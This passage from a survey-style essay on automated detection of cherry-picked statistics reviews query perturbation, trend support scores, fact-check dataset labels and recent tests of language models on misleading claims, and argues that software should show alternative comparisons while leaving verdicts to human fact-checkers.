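This is 0.99 / 1.665 − 1 = −0.41 for the two terms and 1.17 / 1.665 − 1 = −0.30 for FactCheck.org's comparison. Negative values weaken the claim.

The other is a score for how sensible each alternative is. For example, comparing 13-year periods would be odd, and adoptions in the 1970s have nothing to do with Giuliani. Wu and colleagues give more weight to settings close to the original claim, and extra weight to periods four or eight years apart, because New York mayors serve four-year terms. The software can then list the alternatives that weaken the claim most at a given score.

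The software can also work backwards from the claimed figure to find out what a vague claim means. Giuliani did not say which years he was comparing, so the software starts with an obvious reading, 1993 against 2001, and tries similar comparisons to find ones that give 65% to 70%. Searching for a query that returns the claimed number is risky, as discussed earlier, but it is safer here because it only recovers the speaker's calculation, and the software still has to test the alternatives.

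Wu and colleagues also define overall scores. "Fairness" is the average relative strength of the alternatives, weighted by how sensible they are, so a negative score means that the claim overstates its case. "Robustness" ignores alternatives that strengthen the claim:

robustness = exp(−weighted average of the squared weakening)

If a checker considers only the two alternatives to Giuliani's claim above and weights them equally, fairness is (−0.41 − 0.30) / 2, or about −0.35, and robustness is exp(−(0.41² + 0.30²) / 2), or about 0.88. One alternative cuts the rise to 17% and the other eliminates it, yet 0.88 looks reassuring on a scale that ends at 1. The alternatives are much more informative than the robustness score, which for a ratio like this one cannot fall below 0.37 even if every alternative shows adoptions dropping to zero.

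### Support for a trend

A simpler measure comes from Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues (2020), in *On Detecting Cherry-picked Trendlines*. They define the support for a statement as the share of valid comparisons that agree with it:

support = comparisons that agree with the statement / all valid comparisons

Suppose a statistic has the values 10, 14, 11, 12 and 13 over five years, and a politician says it is "down since the second year". That is correct, but the other start years give a different answer:

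| Start year | Value then | Value in year 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | −1 |
| 3 | 11 | 13 | +2 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | +1 |

Only one of the four start years shows a fall, so support is 25%. If the end year can vary too, three of the ten possible comparisons show a fall, all starting from the peak in year 2, so support is 30%.

The method can also produce a better statement. In the table, "up by 1 to 3" has 75% support, and no narrower range covers as many comparisons.

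Asudeh and colleagues tested the measure on an obviously false claim, that summer in the Northern Hemisphere was colder than winter. Some days fit the claim. In Ann Arbor, Michigan, the average temperature was 58°F on 18 August 2012 and 66°F on 15 March. The researchers used weather records from 36 cities to compare summer days with winter days in the same city. Support was about 1.7% overall and ranged by city from under 0.01% in Vancouver to 10% in Beersheba, Israel.

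Much of the paper is about speed. With 42,000 hourly records, the new method took 0.01 seconds, compared with 1,709 seconds for an adaptation of Wu and colleagues' method. The difference rarely matters for political claims, because 30 years of annual figures have only 435 possible pairs of years.

### Who decides which alternatives are reasonable?

Support depends on which comparisons count as valid. Sometimes this is clear from the claim. For instance, a comparison of unemployment under two presidents should use dates when each was in office. Otherwise, Asudeh and colleagues leave the choice to someone who knows the subject, for whom they say it is "not difficult".

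That seems optimistic, because two experts could easily disagree about which starting year to use. Suppose a new government took office in the second year of the example above. "Down since we took office" is then the natural comparison, and its 25% support is no reason to reject it. A critic might prefer to start from the first year, before the government could have affected anything, which gives a rise of 3. The experts would probably disagree more if they supported different parties.

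Turning points cause a similar problem. If a figure rises from 10 to 14 over five years and then drops to 13, "down since last year" has only 20% support, but the drop may be the most important thing in the data. *Perturbation-based Detection and Resolution of Cherry-picking* (Asudeh, Wu and colleagues) classifies an outcome with low support as cherry-picked, whether or not anyone intended it. I would instead treat low support as a reason to look closer.

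The alternative figures can also be one-sided. Wu and colleagues' answer to Giuliani compares his two terms, but his claim was about what happened to adoptions while he was mayor. Adoptions rose during his first term and fell during his second, so the two totals nearly match, and the −1% leaves out the early rise just as his own figure left out the later fall. The same group's earlier paper, *Toward Computational Fact-Checking*, used FactCheck.org's 17%. They switched because single years fluctuate more, which is a fair reason, but the two figures give quite different impressions of his record.

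The same kind of search can also help someone defend a claim. *Finding Convincing Views to Endorse a Claim* (2024) describes software that looks for ways to divide a dataset so that the results support a given statement. The software is meant to find claims that hold across natural groups of people, but a campaign could use such a tool to find the most flattering comparison.

Some misleading claims have no parameter to vary. Asudeh and colleagues give the example of Donald Trump's tweet that Black unemployment was at its lowest recorded rate "because of my policies". Comparing the rate with those on other dates can show whether it was a record, but not whether his policies caused it.

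A person also has to check that the software has interpreted the claim correctly. Asudeh and colleagues' 2020 paper treats Giuliani's "65 to 70 percent" as an adoption rate that rose from 65% to 70%, when he meant that the number of adoptions rose by 65 to 70 percent. Every alternative calculated from that reading would be irrelevant.

### How datasets label misleading claims

PolitiFact has ratings for claims of this kind. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) describes a "half true" claim as partially accurate but leaving out important details or taking things out of context, and a "mostly true" claim as accurate but needing clarification or additional information.

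QuanTemp gives the label Conflicting to claims rated "half true", "mostly true", "cherrypicking", "not the full story" or "depends on how you do the math". A claim that needs a small clarification therefore gets the same label as one that badly distorts the data. The merging is also inconsistent, since QuanTemp lists "misleading", two Pinocchios and three Pinocchios under both False and Conflicting.

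Conflicting had the lowest F1 of the three labels, whatever evidence the classifier received:

| Label | Search with the claim | Search with ClaimDecomp questions | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 51.59 | 51.82 | 56.86 |
| False | 70.60 | 79.82 | 82.92 |
| Conflicting | 35.27 | 39.72 | 48.79 |

Gold evidence raised the score on the Conflicting label by 9 points compared with the questions, more than on either of the other labels, but the score was still below 50. The larger gain makes sense because a fact-checker's article usually explains what the speaker left out.

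When V and colleagues added non-numerical claims to the training data, the score for the Conflicting label, using gold evidence, fell from 48.79 to 33.78, while the scores for True and False rose slightly. Perhaps numerical claims get mixed ratings for different reasons than other claims do. None of these scores measures how well a system detects cherry-picking, because the Conflicting label covers so much else.

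TSVer comes closer with its label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which it takes from AVeriTeC. But the label covers both claims on which sources disagree and cherry-picked claims, which can mislead even if every source agrees on the data. Strong and Vlachos also report only overall verdict scores, so it is unclear how well the models did on this label. A much better test would have a separate label for correct but selective figures and include the comparison the speaker left out.

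### What recent tests show

Language models seem to be poor at noticing what a chart leaves out. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026), all the models tested did poorly at identifying cherry-picking in line charts, typically scoring at or near zero. They did better on manipulated scales, which are visible in the image. To be sure that a start date was cherry-picked, a model would need the full data series, including the earlier years that the chart omits.

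The opposite error is to find fault with everything. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) asked six models to review statistical claims for problems, and all six criticised every valid claim. The paper therefore had to check whether each model had found the specific flaw. A checker that asks a model "is this statistic misleading?" will probably have the same problem, so a high detection rate would mean little unless the checker was also tested on fair claims.

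A GPT-based classifier of misleading posts, described in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), shows a milder version of this. It flagged 92.3% of the claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false, but also 47.8% of those rated true or mostly true. If the two groups were equal in size, about a third of the flagged claims would be ones PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true. Some of those flags may be reasonable, since a mostly true claim can still mislead. The comparison included no half-true claims, which would have been the most interesting.

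*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) used PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024. Models were unreliable even with reasoning and web search, but performed well when given context from a curated database of fact-checks. Such a database only helps with claims that someone has already checked.

### Should software give a verdict?

One argument for giving verdicts is that many people who doubt a claim have neither the time nor the expertise to analyse the data, as Wu and colleagues point out, and a list of percentages may not help them much. PolitiFact already rates misleading claims, so the task is possible in principle. Caulfield, mentioned in the previous section, is optimistic about automating most of the work. QuanTemp and TSVer also treat the verdict as something for software to predict.

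Others want software to do the research and leave the judgement to people. Asudeh and colleagues say that a human has to translate complicated claims and provide suitable data. Journalists have also been reluctant to rely on automatic verdicts. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), cited by Strong and Vlachos, argue that fact-checkers need justifications they can evaluate critically. A verdict with a good justification would meet that need, so this is an argument against unexplained verdicts more than against verdicts in general.

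Adair, a journalism professor, and Yang, a computer scientist who helped develop query perturbation, write in *Turning Computers into Fact-Checkers* (2014) that each claim takes hours of research before a verdict, including time spent clarifying vague statements. Software that identified the time periods behind Giuliani's claim and calculated the alternatives would save much of that time, even if it didn't judge whether the claim was misleading.

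*How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026) suggests that software could show the data a claim leaves out. If a claim about unemployment omits some months, the software could draw the full series, and if a claim seems cherry-picked, it could show the excluded data beside the selected data. *MithraDetective* (2020) presents a similar interactive tool for trends, which gives a support score and better-supported alternatives.

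*The Case for Claim Difficulty Assessment in Automatic Fact Checking* (2021) includes a claim from Florida that "Midtown crime is up by 30 percent the last quarter", which PolitiFact rated Mostly False. The paper labels the claim unjudgeable because it is ambiguous, and a web search for it returned a page about office leasing in Manhattan. Software should ask for clarification in such a case.

Models with the same evidence can also give different answers when a claim leaves a term undefined. *CAAFC* (2026) discusses a claim that living standards were lower at the end of the last government than at the beginning. One model's answer was that figures for GDP per person supported the claim, but that the claim did not specify a measure of living standards. Another model, Gemma, accepted the claim without that objection. The fact-checkers had rated the claim true, so a test that counts only labels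 would favour Gemma, but many readers would want to know that the answer depends on using GDP per person.

On present evidence, the better approach is the cautious one, in which software judges only whether a figure matches the data and then shows what other comparisons give. For Giuliani, it would report that the 66.5% figure is correct when 1996–2001 is compared with 1990–1995, that four of the earlier years were before he took office, and that the other comparisons give +17% and −1%. A fact-checker can then decide how to label the claim.

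Choosing which alternative figures to show can also introduce bias. Developers can limit this bias by setting the rules before looking at the results, and they should apply the same rules to every political party. For claims about a politician's record, for example, the software could always show the full series, the change from the year before the politician took office, and the figures for each term.
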